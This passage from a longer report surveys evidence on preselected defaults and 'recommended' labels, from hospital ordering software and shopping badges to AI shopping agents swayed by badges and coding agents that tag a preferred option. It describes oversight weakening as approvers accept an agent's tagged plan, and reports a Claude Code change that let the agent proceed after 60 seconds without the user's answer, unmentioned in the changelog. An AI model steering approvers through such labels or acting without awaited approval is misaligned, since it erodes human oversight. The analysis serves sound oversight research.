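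Such a test would also need to present plans as AI agents now do. The sepsis system gave a treatment, a risk level and a sentence or two on how it reached them, and the flight computer drew a line on a map, whereas a language model writes several paragraphs in favour of each plan. Physicians who could adapt a bare recommendation might find it harder to depart from one that comes with a fluent argument like the chatbot's in the fund experiment.

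## Preselected defaults in hospital ordering and prescribing

The trauma staff and sepsis physicians in these experiments spent a minute or two on each simulated patient. Hospital software shows doctors preset options for real patients all day and records every order, so researchers can change or remove a default and compare doctors' orders before and after.

### How an electronic health record presents a choice

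An *electronic health record* is the software in which a hospital keeps patients' files and doctors order drugs, tests and scans. When a doctor prescribes a painkiller, a form opens with fields for the dose, how often to take it and how many tablets the pharmacy should hand over. The hospital decides whether each field opens empty or with a value already in it. If the tablet field opens with 30 in it, the doctor can keep that number without doing anything, but to prescribe 12 the doctor has to click on the field, delete the number and type the new one.

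An *order set* is a bundle of orders that doctors commonly place together, such as those for patients recovering from a certain operation. The hospital can tick some items in advance, and when the doctor signs, every item still ticked is ordered. In Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*, the Chicago paediatrician Rishi Agrawal objects to order sets that open with all the drugs already ticked, because doctors may order them without thinking.

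The software can also favour an option through its search results. *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*, a 2026 trial analysis, describes an ordering screen that switches to the generic version of a drug unless the doctor specifies otherwise. The same screen may also suggest up to three alternatives that would cost the patient less.

Most of these settings are preselections, because the pharmacy dispenses nothing until the doctor signs. A few are defaults in the full sense, such as an automatic stop time that ends a course of antibiotics unless a doctor renews it.

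### Switching a default on and off

The clearest evidence that preselected defaults change orders comes from an experiment with platelet counts, a blood test that a hospital wanted doctors to order after transfusions. Doctors ordered it for 7% of patients before the hospital made it the default and for 59.4% afterwards. When the researchers removed the default, the share fell to 7.5%. Training or a new guideline could explain the rise but probably not the fall. The fall also suggests that the doctors had not formed a lasting habit of ordering the test.

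That experiment appears in a 2023 review, *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, which covers nine changes of default. All nine moved orders in the intended direction, but the reviewers judged three of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Most researchers do not reverse the change, so they need another way to establish what doctors would have ordered without the new default.

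Patel and colleagues (2015) studied a new ordering screen at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, that listed only generic equivalents when a doctor searched for a brand-name drug. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a literature review, they compared 204 physicians who had the new screen with 51 who did not. Generic prescribing rose more among physicians with the new screen, by 10.5 percentage points for beta blockers and 4 points for statins. For proton-pump inhibitors, the difference was 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

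The control group makes it unlikely that a general trend towards generics caused the whole difference, although the study did not randomise physicians. The researchers counted prescriptions, not health outcomes, but this matters less than usual because a generic has the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug. Their change narrowed the list the doctor saw first, which is different from ticking a box in advance.

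Removing options can have a large effect too. The same review describes an emergency department that reduced its order set to a single urine test, after which the daily rate of urine cultures fell by 46.6%. The size of that effect is uncertain because there was no control group and the interval ran from 15.6% to 66.2%.

*Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (2025) examined a health system that made 90 days the default supply for statins. The share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. The adjusted increase was 20.3 percentage points relative to levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine used as the comparison. Before the change, Hispanic patients received 90-day prescriptions 19.9 points less often than non-Hispanic white patients, and afterwards the gap was 6.9 points. Gaps for Black patients, those with Medicaid and those in poorer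 areas disappeared.

The researchers also checked whether longer prescriptions led to more changes of drug or dose within the 90 days, and found no difference (2.8% and 2.6%). Here the default removed variation that had no evident medical reason, but a default can remove medically justified variation in the same way.

### Imaging during palliative radiotherapy

Sonam Sharma and colleagues tested a default imaging order for radiotherapy in five Penn practices, with 21 radiation oncologists and 1,188 courses of treatment. Radiotherapy teams often take an X-ray or CT scan before each session to position the patient, but according to guidelines, daily imaging is unnecessary when the aim is only to relieve symptoms. The researchers added a default order for no daily imaging, which doctors could change to another frequency. They used a *stepped-wedge trial*, in which every site gets the change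 but at different times, so sites still waiting serve as controls.

The share of courses with daily imaging fell 36 points, from 68.2% to 32.4%. After adjustment for other factors, the drop was 18.8 points, according to the medical news site The Hospitalist, so nearly half of the raw change may have had other causes. The adjusted drops for the university practice alone (22.3 points) and the four community practices alone (27.5 points) were both larger than the drop for the two groups combined, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the statistical model.

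The design supports a causal claim better than a simple before-and-after comparison would. But the university practice changed first and the community practices followed, and with so few steps, a single unrelated event around the time of one step could distort the result. The study reported imaging but did not measure how patients fared.

### How many opioid tablets

Guidelines and pharmacology made the right choice fairly clear for daily imaging and generic drugs, but the right number of opioid tablets after an injury varies with the patient. Too few may leave someone in pain, and leftover tablets can be misused.

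Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*, studied an emergency department that replaced a preset quantity of 20 tablets with a blank field, without telling the doctors.

| Tablets prescribed | With 20 preset | With the field blank |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Exactly 20 | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| More than 20 | 7.1% | 8.8% |

Almost all the prescriptions that changed from 20 tablets became smaller. The preset had apparently led doctors to give about a quarter of patients more tablets than the doctors would have chosen themselves. It may also have led them to give a few patients fewer, since prescriptions above 20 became slightly more common.

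Santistevan and colleagues argue that the wider spread may mean doctors were matching prescriptions better to each patient's pain, but they had no pain scores to test this. They acknowledge that each doctor may have replaced the hospital's number with their own usual one. The department also prescribed opioids to fewer discharged adults in the second period, 107 of every 1,000 instead of 152, so other things were changing too.

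Two other emergency departments did the opposite, replacing a blank field with a default of 10 tablets. In *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018) found that the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. The share for 20 tablets fell from 22.8% to 16.1%, and the share for 11 to 19 fell from 33.5% to 20.1%. Chiu and colleagues (2018) likewise linked a lower default of 12 tablets to smaller prescriptions after surgery.

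Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, examined which prescribers changed their behavior when a default was removed, using opioid prescriptions from 2017 and 2018 at a hospital in Memphis. After the hospital removed a preset quantity of 20 tablets, the average prescription fell from 18.2 to 15.4 tablets. Emergency doctors, trainees and other emergency prescribers cut their prescriptions by about five or six tablets, as did senior surgeons. Surgical trainees, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked with them, barely changed theirs.

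Lord and colleagues suspect that these groups had got used to prescribing 20, because senior surgeons treating similar patients did reduce their quantities. If so, a default can continue to influence prescribing after it is removed, although the doctors in the platelet experiment immediately returned to their old rate. The data are not enough to confirm this explanation, since the trainees may have seen patients with worse injuries.

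### Randomised trials of opioid defaults

All four opioid studies compare prescriptions before and after a change made while many hospitals and regulators were trying to reduce opioid use. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) show how misleading such comparisons can be in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*. They randomly assigned 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx to either a preset of 10 tablets or their usual settings, which were mostly 30 or blank. The trial covered 21,331 patients with new prescriptions.

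The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new preset, and from 28.4% to 36.0% at the control sites, where the software did not change. A before-and-after comparison of the preset sites alone would have put the preset's effect at about 16 percentage points, about twice the adjusted estimate of 7.6.

The preset's effect on the average quantity is less certain than the shift towards prescriptions of 10 or fewer tablets, which is visible in the raw figures. Bachhuber and colleagues estimate a reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription, but this depends on their statistical adjustment. The unadjusted average fell by about 7 tablets with the preset and by about 10 without it.

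Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, randomised the preset quantity on opioid prescriptions in two emergency departments without telling the prescribers. The quantity field showed 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or was blank, so that the prescriber had to enter a number. Over 4,320 prescriptions by 104 prescribers, each extra tablet in the preset added 0.19 tablets to the prescription, according to MDedge's *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing*. Raising the preset from 5 to 15 should therefore add about two tablets. The measured difference was 1.8, according to HCPLive's *Altering EHR settings reduces amount prescribed opioids*.

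A figure of 0.19 would result if about 19 in every 100 prescriptions used the preset number, whatever it was. That is close to the 17 in 100 from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires, so preset options seem to influence working professionals about as much as they influence students answering hypothetical questions.

George (2020) notes in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* that Montoy and colleagues did not track undertreated pain or return visits. Bachhuber and colleagues found no significant difference overall in repeat prescriptions, clinic visits, emergency visits or hospital stays in the 30 days after the prescription.

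Some patients may have done worse despite that overall result. American law puts the prescription opioids with the highest risk of abuse, such as oxycodone, in schedule II. The 10-tablet preset raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 points more among patients who received these drugs than among patients on weaker opioids, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. The patients on schedule II drugs were probably in more pain, and 10 tablets may not have been enough for some of them. The comparison was one of several exploratory ones the researchers ran, so it needs confirmation.

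### A referral that goes ahead after 48 hours

The opioid presets still needed a doctor's signature, but Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested a default that took effect unless the clinician opted out. Their trial, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, included 562 patients at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Palliative care specialists treat pain and other symptoms of serious illness, often while other treatment continues. Each week, an algorithm scored the records of patients with advanced cancer, and staff checked its selections. In seven randomly chosen clinics, the patient's clinician then received a message explaining why the patient should see a palliative care specialist. Unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours and gave a reason, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered an appointment.

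Clinicians let the referral go ahead for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%). Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in these clinics had seen a specialist, compared with 8.3% in the clinics with usual care. Because the clinics were randomised, the trial supports a causal claim about the whole package. It can't separate the effect of the default from any effects of the algorithm, the written reasons, the demand for a justification and the nurse's call.

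The 89.5% figure does not distinguish clinicians who agreed with the referral from any who never opened the message. Patients had to answer the nurse, and only 166 of the 265 accepted, so in effect they screened out more referrals than their clinicians did. Of the four patients who gave a reason for declining, two said they already had too many appointments.

Parikh and colleagues also reported that, among patients who died during the trial, 6.5% in the default clinics had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% in the other clinics, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Quality of life did not differ, but only about half of the patients who completed the first questionnaire also completed one after 24 weeks, so a benefit could have gone undetected.

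### Defaults on a form about dying

Patients also see preselected answers when they fill in an *advance directive*, a document that sets out what care they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. Halpern and colleagues studied defaults on such forms in the United States, and *Structuring healthcare advance directives* tested them with Chinese cancer patients near the end of life. When the form preselected care focused on comfort, 32.6% kept that choice, compared with 16.3% who chose it on a form with nothing preselected. When it preselected care to prolong life, 66.0% kept that choice, compared with 37.2% who chose it on the matching form without a preselection.

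The researchers conclude that the patients had no deep preferences about treatment. Their figures do not support a claim that strong, because about two-thirds of patients rejected the comfort option even when it was preselected. On the two forms without a preselection, 58.1% and 37.2% of patients chose life-prolonging care. Preselecting life-prolonging care therefore added between 8 and 29 points, depending on which of these forms is the comparison.

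In this case, there is a more basic problem with judging orders by outcomes. The right answer depends on what the patient values, so no later measurement can show which answer was right. A preselection cannot help a patient find the correct answer if the only standard is the patient's own preference, which the form may have changed.

### Doses and times that nobody changed

The trials measure how often doctors keep a preset, but seldom whether keeping it was a mistake. Error reports are the best source on such mistakes. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, analysed 324 reports of errors involving default values in health records. The errors included 200 wrong times, 71 wrong doses and 28 misused automatic stops. In 128 of the 168 reports that gave the source of the wrong value, someone had failed to change a default.

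In 314 of the 324 cases, the error did not harm the patient. Four patients suffered temporary harm:

- One received too high a dose of a muscle relaxant because staff accepted the default.
- One received an extra dose of morphine because the default time fell too soon after the previous dose.
- One patient's temperature spiked after a default stop time had cancelled an antibiotic.
- One patient's sodium kept rising because a default note assigned a drug to respiratory therapy. The nurses held back, wrongly assuming that the therapists were giving it.

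The last two errors were omissions, so the nurses had no unusual dose to question. The default also made it look as if the matter had been dealt with.

These counts can't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many default values staff accepted correctly in the same years. They probably also miss many errors. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts began with 1,249 reports and kept only the 487 that contained the word "default" before checking which were relevant. The counts would leave out a nurse's report that "the computer had the wrong time," as well as any error that nobody noticed.

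The Authority recommended checking whether staff can easily tell typed values from those the system filled in. In nine reports, the default no longer matched current practice and needed changing.

### Typical patients and exceptions

The hospital studies show that experts often keep a preset option even in work they know well. Time pressure is a plausible reason, but none of the studies measured it. Bachhuber and colleagues found no significant difference between emergency departments and primary care, but their study included only four emergency departments and could easily have missed a difference.

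A default that suits most patients can reduce errors overall while increasing them for the other patients. Suppose a preset dose is right for 90 patients in 100 and wrong for the other 10, and doctors choosing from a blank field are right 80% of the time for both groups. Without the preset, they make 18 mistakes with the typical patients and 2 with the exceptions. Suppose the preset raises their accuracy to 97% for typical patients but lowers it to 50% for exceptions, because some doctors don't notice that the case is unusual. Mistakes with typical patients then fall to about 3, and mistakes with exceptions rise to 5.

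The preset cuts total mistakes from 20 to about 8, preventing about 15 with typical patients and adding 3 with exceptional ones. If a mistake with an exceptional patient does more than five times as much harm as one with a typical patient, the preset does harm overall, which a hospital that counts only mistakes would miss. Few field studies measure outcomes closely enough to check this. Hospitals would have to look for signs such as the possible rise in emergency visits among patients on stronger opioids.

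### From repeated orders to a single plan

Hospitals can make defaults work partly because they face the same choice thousands of times. They can start from a guideline, count how often doctors override the default, and change it if patients do worse. The company in the migration example moves its customer records only once, so it has no earlier cases that could show whether the agent preselected a bad plan. It also has no guideline that ranks the replication plan above the weekend plan, and whichever plan the manager picks, nobody will learn how the other would have gone.

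But the agent examines the database before it preselects anything, whereas a preset of 10 tablets is the same for a sprained wrist and a broken leg. If the agent notices what is unusual about a case, it could choose suitably where a fixed default would do harm. The danger is that the approver assumes it has noticed when it hasn't. The Tennessee trial comes closest to this situation, since an algorithm selected each patient individually and clinicians stopped only about one referral in ten. That may have been the right number, but the trial included no deliberately bad referrals to test whether clinicians would catch them.

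The doctors also knew more about their field than a manager may know about databases. If trained clinicians follow the preset in about one prescription in five, a less knowledgeable approver may well follow it more often. The hospital studies cannot confirm this, and the Memphis results were mixed. Emergency trainees responded to the blank field as strongly as their seniors, but surgical trainees did not.

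The findings apply more directly to the details inside a plan. Choosing a migration plan, like choosing an order set, means accepting everything in it. Besides the two weeks of syncing, the replication plan might set the hour of the switch and delete the old database afterwards. The manager accepts these details along with the plan, even if the agent labels nothing as recommended and she compares the three plans carefully. Like the default note about respiratory therapy, a line such as "the database team will verify the backup" could lead everyone to think that someone else is doing it.

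Many of these details, such as how long to keep the old copy and whether to rehearse the switch, recur across projects. A company could set defaults for them by policy, as a hospital does for doses, and count how often managers change them. It could leave blank the values that depend on something the agent can't see, such as the date the finance department closes its books. A blank date field forces the manager to enter something, as the blank quantity field did in the trial by Montoy and colleagues, but she may still type her usual date.

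## Badges on shopping platforms, and how people and AI shoppers respond

Unlike hospitals, which set defaults for their own staff, shopping platforms mark products for customers and usually earn a commission when those customers buy. A platform may therefore have its own reasons for marking one product over another.

### What a badge stands for

Amazon describes different criteria for each of its badges. "Best Seller" goes to the product with the highest recent sales in its category, which may be a narrow one. "Amazon's Choice" highlights well-rated, well-priced products that can ship immediately. "Overall Pick" goes to products with at least four stars that shoppers buy often and seldom return. Amazon doesn't publish how it weighs these criteria. Booking.com, a hotel booking site, gives a thumbs-up symbol and more visibility in search results to hotels in its preferred partner programme,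 which must perform well and pay a higher commission.

When several sellers offer the same kettle, Amazon also chooses whose offer the "Add to Cart" button selects, and many shoppers never notice. Sellers call this spot the Buy Box, and Amazon calls it the featured offer. It is a preselection, because a shopper who presses the button accepts that seller unless she opens a separate list and picks another. The badge, by contrast, influences which kettle she buys. She accepts the seller along with the kettle, much as the manager accepts the details of a migration plan along with the plan.

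In its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission said nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box, which preselects one seller's offer. That figure overstates how much the preselection influences shoppers, because many products have only one seller, and the featured offer may be the one shoppers would have picked anyway.

### Separating the badge from rank and quality

Badged products sell more than others, but this is weak evidence that the badges increase sales. Best-seller badges go to products that already sell well, and Overall Pick goes to products that shoppers already like. A jump in sales around the day a badge appears may therefore be the reason for the badge rather than its effect. Badged products also often appear near the top of the page. If a badge does raise sales, the extra sales help the product keep the badge.

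The travel site Expedia showed some users hotels in random order, which let researchers isolate the effect of rank. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, found that a higher position brought a hotel more clicks, but that people who had clicked were no more likely to book it. On this evidence, a badge that comes with a higher position on the page will seem to attract more clicks than it does by itself.

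*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) offers the closest equivalent to the badge, a comparison of near-identical listings on eBay's British site. Listings from sellers with the "top rated seller" badge did better, and the advantage was larger where few rivals had the badge. Matching the goods removes most differences in the product, but badged sellers may also be better sellers, which could explain some of the advantage. Similarly, in the migration example, an agent that tagged two of its three plans would probably influence the manager less than one that tagged a single plan.

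Randomising the mark avoids these problems. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 30 people recruited online 50 choices each between two similar products from a shop catalogue. In some trials, one product carried an added line of text, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made it a top pick. The added line raised the chance that people chose the product by 9.9 percentage points on average, and most of that seems to have come from the Wirecutter line. A lower price raised that chance by 9.4 points and a higher rating by 5, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero in such a small sample. The 9.9-point average covers ten different texts, including offers of free shipping, so it only roughly measures what a badge does.

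When shoppers must choose between two products, any sales a badge adds to one are taken from the other. In a real shop, a badge may also attract people who would otherwise have bought nothing or bought elsewhere. One platform's sales records can't separate these groups. They also can't show whether buyers were happier than they would have been with the product they would otherwise have chosen, which matters most in judging whether the badge was good advice.

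### Spending more on a chatbot's advice

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) studied real purchases made with advice from an AI chatbot instead of a badge. They gave each of 265 laboratory participants 15 euros to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon, and participants kept whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

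Participants who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the steering version, averaging more than one euro, or about 7% of the budget. In an article on ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Zac and Gal report no meaningful difference between the groups in the Amazon ratings of what they bought, and conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality.

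The evidence on spending is stronger than the evidence on quality. Participants spent money they could have kept, and they were randomly assigned to advisers. Star ratings are a poor measure of quality, as Cherep and colleagues note from earlier research, and a participant may have paid an extra euro for a brand or a cut she liked. The comparison does rule out the explanation that the chatbots found products other buyers rated more highly.

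Trust doesn't explain the extra spending either. Participants who used a chatbot reported less trust than those who searched, and they found the task harder. Zac and Gal point to two other causes. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. The steering version also used slightly warmer language. In one conversation about a plain black T-shirt, it acknowledged the cheaper options, then suggested investing a bit more in a shirt that would last longer.

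The selection of brands resembles a label only in its wording. It influences the shopper earlier, because it determines which products they consider at all. An AI agent that writes three migration plans influences the manager in the same way before it tags any of them, and removing the tag would not remove that influence.

### Badges that serve the platform

A shopping platform may rank products differently from the shopper because some products earn it more, whereas the adviser in the pandering model ranks the plans as the manager does. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) found in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* that Amazon ranked its own brands higher in search results than observably similar products. Differences that only Amazon can observe, such as return rates, may justify part of the gap.

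European competition authorities have acted against Amazon over its badges and featured offers. In 2021, the Italian authority fined Amazon about 1.13 billion euros for reserving advantages such as the Prime label, a badge for fast delivery, for sellers who used Amazon's own warehouses and delivery. Amazon challenged the decision in court. The European Commission examined the Buy Box, which shows the featured offer, and was concerned that Amazon's rules favoured its own retail business and the sellers who paid for its logistics. It closed the case in December 2022 without finding an infringement, after Amazon made binding commitments to treat all sellers equally when selecting the featured offer and to show a second offer when one differs enough in price or delivery.

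The second offer adds an option but leaves the preselection in place. The default experiments suggest this will change few purchases unless the alternative is plainly better. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has also forbidden the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings.

Consumer law deals mainly with disclosure. A 2019 amendment to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that conceal payment for a higher place. Under its preamble, payment includes indirect forms such as a higher commission. Marketplaces must also explain the main criteria for their rankings. The ban on concealed payment less clearly covers a hotel that bought only a symbol and not a higher place, though more general rules against misleading practices could still apply.

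Regulators elsewhere have reached similar results through general rules on deception. In 2019, several booking sites promised the British competition authority that they would tell customers when commission affects the order of hotels. An Australian court found that Trivago, a hotel comparison site, had misled users who expected the offer in its top position to be the cheapest. A cheaper offer was available in about two-thirds of listings, and the algorithm gave weight to what booking sites paid per click. In the United States, the student-loan comparison site LendEDU paid $350,000 in 2020 to settle FTC charges that it had sold places in rankings it called objective.

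In the fund experiment, investors followed the bank's chatbot as readily as a neutral one, even though the bank's interest was disclosed. This gives reason to doubt the assumption behind disclosure rules, that people discount advice once they know who pays for it. In the next experiment, an AI agent shopping on a person's behalf responded differently.

### AI agents as shoppers

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to test what influences AI agents that shop for people. The agent saw a page of eight products in two rows of four, with listings copied from Amazon, and had to buy one for a user with no stated requirements. For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, varying prices and ratings, and attaching "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" tags at random.

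The tags were assigned at random, so they were unrelated to rank or quality, which ordinary sales records can't guarantee. The table gives the estimated chance that an agent buys a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time. Its last row combines two of the researchers' estimates, for a seller who pays to move from the bottom row of listings to the top and must carry the "Sponsored" tag.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
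|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Sponsored" tag and top row | about 25% | about 20% | about 11% |

The badge raised a product's purchases to two to four times their former level. Each agent bought only one product, so the gain came from rivals' sales. In the researchers' statistical model, the other seven products together lost 16% of their sales with Claude Sonnet 4, 11% with GPT-4.1 and 36% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller with the badge could have raised its price by 92%, 65% or 138% respectively without losing its share.

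The agents were less likely to choose products tagged as advertising, but only by one or two points. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row, which advertisers can buy, raised a product's chance of being chosen by far more than the tag lowered it. A shop that obeys the disclosure rules can therefore still sell influence over these agents.

Allouah and colleagues did not test people on the same pages, so their results can't establish whether agents overreact. Following the badge isn't necessarily a mistake, either. On Amazon, "Overall Pick" conveys something about returns that the page may not show, and the agents couldn't know that the badge meant nothing in the mock shop. The experiment measures how much weight the models give to a platform's recommendation. Whether that weight is right depends on how reliable the platform is, as it did for the unbiased manager and her 70%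 adviser.

Cherep and colleagues gave people and 17 models the same pairs of products with the same added lines. They describe the models as more susceptible than people, but their figures for the added lines only partly support this. In the comparable trials, the lines shifted people's choices by 9.9 points. Eight models shifted more, up to 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and nine shifted less.

Many models relied much more heavily on customer ratings and often chose the better-rated product regardless of the added text. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the effect of the text on GPT-5 rose from 13 points to 53. No people were tested under those conditions. This is a concern for plan generators, because three competent plans often look about equal, and a mark on one of them has the most influence when they do.

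### Following defaults and suggestions in a points game

Shopping has no agreed right answer, so researchers have also used a game that has one. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), the player chooses among baskets that hold different numbers of several prizes. The player knows how many points each prize is worth but not how many of each a basket contains, and has to pay to uncover each number. The aim is to pick a valuable basket without spending too much on uncovering numbers.

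In some rounds, the game offered the player a default basket, which they could accept or decline. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what each prize was worth. This rule works well when the prizes have similar values, but poorly when a single prize accounts for most of the points. In other rounds, the game suggested a basket at random.

| What the game did | People took that basket | Models took that basket |
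|---|---|---|
| No default | 51% | Most were close to 51% |
| Offered it as the default | 88% | Six models 99–100%; the strongest reasoning models not significantly different from people |
| Suggested it at random before the first choice | 35% | Eight of 14 models significantly more often than people |
| Suggested it at random after the first choice | 25% | Many models 42–77%; some as low as 7–13% |

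Accepting the default raised earnings on average. People's earnings rose from 161 points to 175 with the default, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179, including those that accepted every time. When the suggestions were random, people earned 171 to 174 points, while most models earned between 137 and 166, so the models' high scores with the default didn't show that they chose well.

People were not very discerning either. According to *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, they accepted good and bad defaults about equally often, though they declined both more often than the AI agents did.

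Some of these models are now several generations old, and the stronger ones did better. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, but with moderate reasoning the tested models took it less often than people did. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that agents this robust could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard models. The first author, Manuel Cherep, told Dolan that defaults and suggestions are harder to guard against than attacks. A developer can try to detect and remove an attack, but ordinary choices always come with such cues.

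More reasoning doesn't weaken the effect of every mark. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents running on six newer models through a mock grocery shop, where each chose between two products in six categories. Without any mark, agents picked the target product about half the time. When the shop preselected it, they kept it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a high reasoning setting. When the shop marked it as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

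Halimeh and colleagues interpret this as reasoning that redirects the influence without removing it. A more favorable interpretation is that reasoning made the models better at using claims about quality, which helps when the claims are true. The shop gave only a picture and a short description of each product, so the satisfaction mark was often the best evidence available, and a careful human shopper might have followed it too. Preselection, by contrast, gave no reason to choose a product.

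The models varied widely around these averages. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product less often, dropping from 84% of the time to 48%, which is no more than chance, while GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction mark more often, rising from 91% to 99%.

### Why a second model does not remove the label effect

A manager worried that the tag on the replication plan will influence her might ask another AI model to judge the three plans. Drexler's design relies on independent critics of this kind. But if the second model receives the plans as the agent wrote them, it also receives the "(Recommended)" tag and the order of the list. The tag resembles the satisfaction mark more than the preselected product, because it is a claim about quality. In the grocery experiment, extra reasoning strengthened the effect of that kind of mark.

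Instructions don't reliably stop AI shoppers from being influenced by position and badges. Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore position, but products at the top kept most of their advantage. An instruction to put price first reduced the influence of "Overall Pick", though position still mattered. Cherep and colleagues nearly eliminated the effect of the added text by telling six models that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations. When they told the models that the user values such recommendations highly, the models followed the text almost every time. A manager who uses an instruction like the first to make a model distrust an agent's recommendations also discards whatever the agent learned by inspecting her database.

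Deleting the tag and shuffling the plans before the second model reads them is more dependable, since the model can't be influenced by a tag it doesn't see. But it still reads the descriptions, all of which were written by the agent that favoured the replication plan. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI buyers, without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Three-quarters of the individual rewrites made no significant difference, but one gained nearly 24 points. A plan generator could unintentionally produce the same effect by describing the plan it favours more fully.

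The second model also has its own biases. Given the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one of them 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25% of the time. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom one. If the two models agree on the replication plan, they may share a bias or an error, as the manager and the agent did in the earlier calculation with shared errors.

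Even a perfectly independent evaluator would not end the label effect, because its recommendation would become a new label. If the evaluator reports that the weekend plan is best, the manager again has three plans with one marked, and the mark now has the authority of a review. She could still confirm it without reading. If the evaluator acts on its own pick, a label can no longer influence her, but the human choice that the safety design relied on is also gone. A list of each plan's faults, with no winner named, would leave her to compare the plans and would be closer to the status displays that misled pilots less than commands did.

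## Recommended options and approval records in AI coding agents

Programmers using AI coding agents already get option sets like the migration manager's. A single model writes the options, marks one as recommended and acts on the answer, without the independent critics in Drexler's design. The companies that make these agents have repeatedly changed how long the agent waits for an answer, and Anthropic has published figures on how often people refuse what its agent proposes.

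### One sentence per option

OpenAI added a question tool to Codex, its coding agent, in January 2026. Shijie Rao's *Feat: request user input tool* sets out the format the model has to follow. The model may ask one to three questions at a time, but should ask only one unless several independent decisions are holding up the work. For each question, it offers two or three options, puts the recommended one first and adds "(Recommended)" to its label. Each label has at most five words, and one short sentence explains what choosing the option would mean.

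The posted copy of Claude Code's source contains much the same instruction, so two competing products tell the model to tag its preferred option as recommended and list it first. Rao's wording lets the model leave out options when a question is open-ended. For questions with options, it is written as if the model always prefers one, even when the right answer depends on something only the user knows.

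In this format, the manager would learn in one sentence that the replication plan takes two weeks and interrupts the service for a few minutes, but not whether it includes the step that checks the copied records. She could say which drawback she would rather accept, but she couldn't judge whether the plan is sound.

Claude Code has a separate dialog in which the agent presents a plan for approval. The user can read the plan in detail, but decides only whether to accept that one plan. A manager who used both dialogs would first compare three plans with little detail about each, then examine one plan without any alternatives to compare it with.

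Codex returns the user's answer to the model as the selected option plus any text typed under "Other". Rao's format has no field for whether the selected option carried the tag or how long the question was on the screen. To tell whether the manager had simply taken the tagged plan, an auditor would need the original question as well as her answer.

### The sixty-second timer

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, in which the agent no longer waited indefinitely for an answer to a question. The developer Olaf Alders later compared the code of successive versions. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion article in favour of a different kind of software tool, summarises his analysis.

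After 60 seconds without a reply, Claude Code's question tool sent the model a message that the user might be away and that it should continue. The dialog showed a countdown only for the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered only part of a longer question, Claude Code submitted that part and the model guessed the rest. None of the thirty entries in the version's changelog mentioned the timer.

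On 2 July, a user named Aleksey Nogin reported the Claude Code behaviour on GitHub. Within an hour, another user had posted an undocumented setting that changed the timer. The report eventually drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. In the blog post *make claude code wait for your answer again*, a user complained that the 60-second timer was shorter than the time they had spent choosing lunch.

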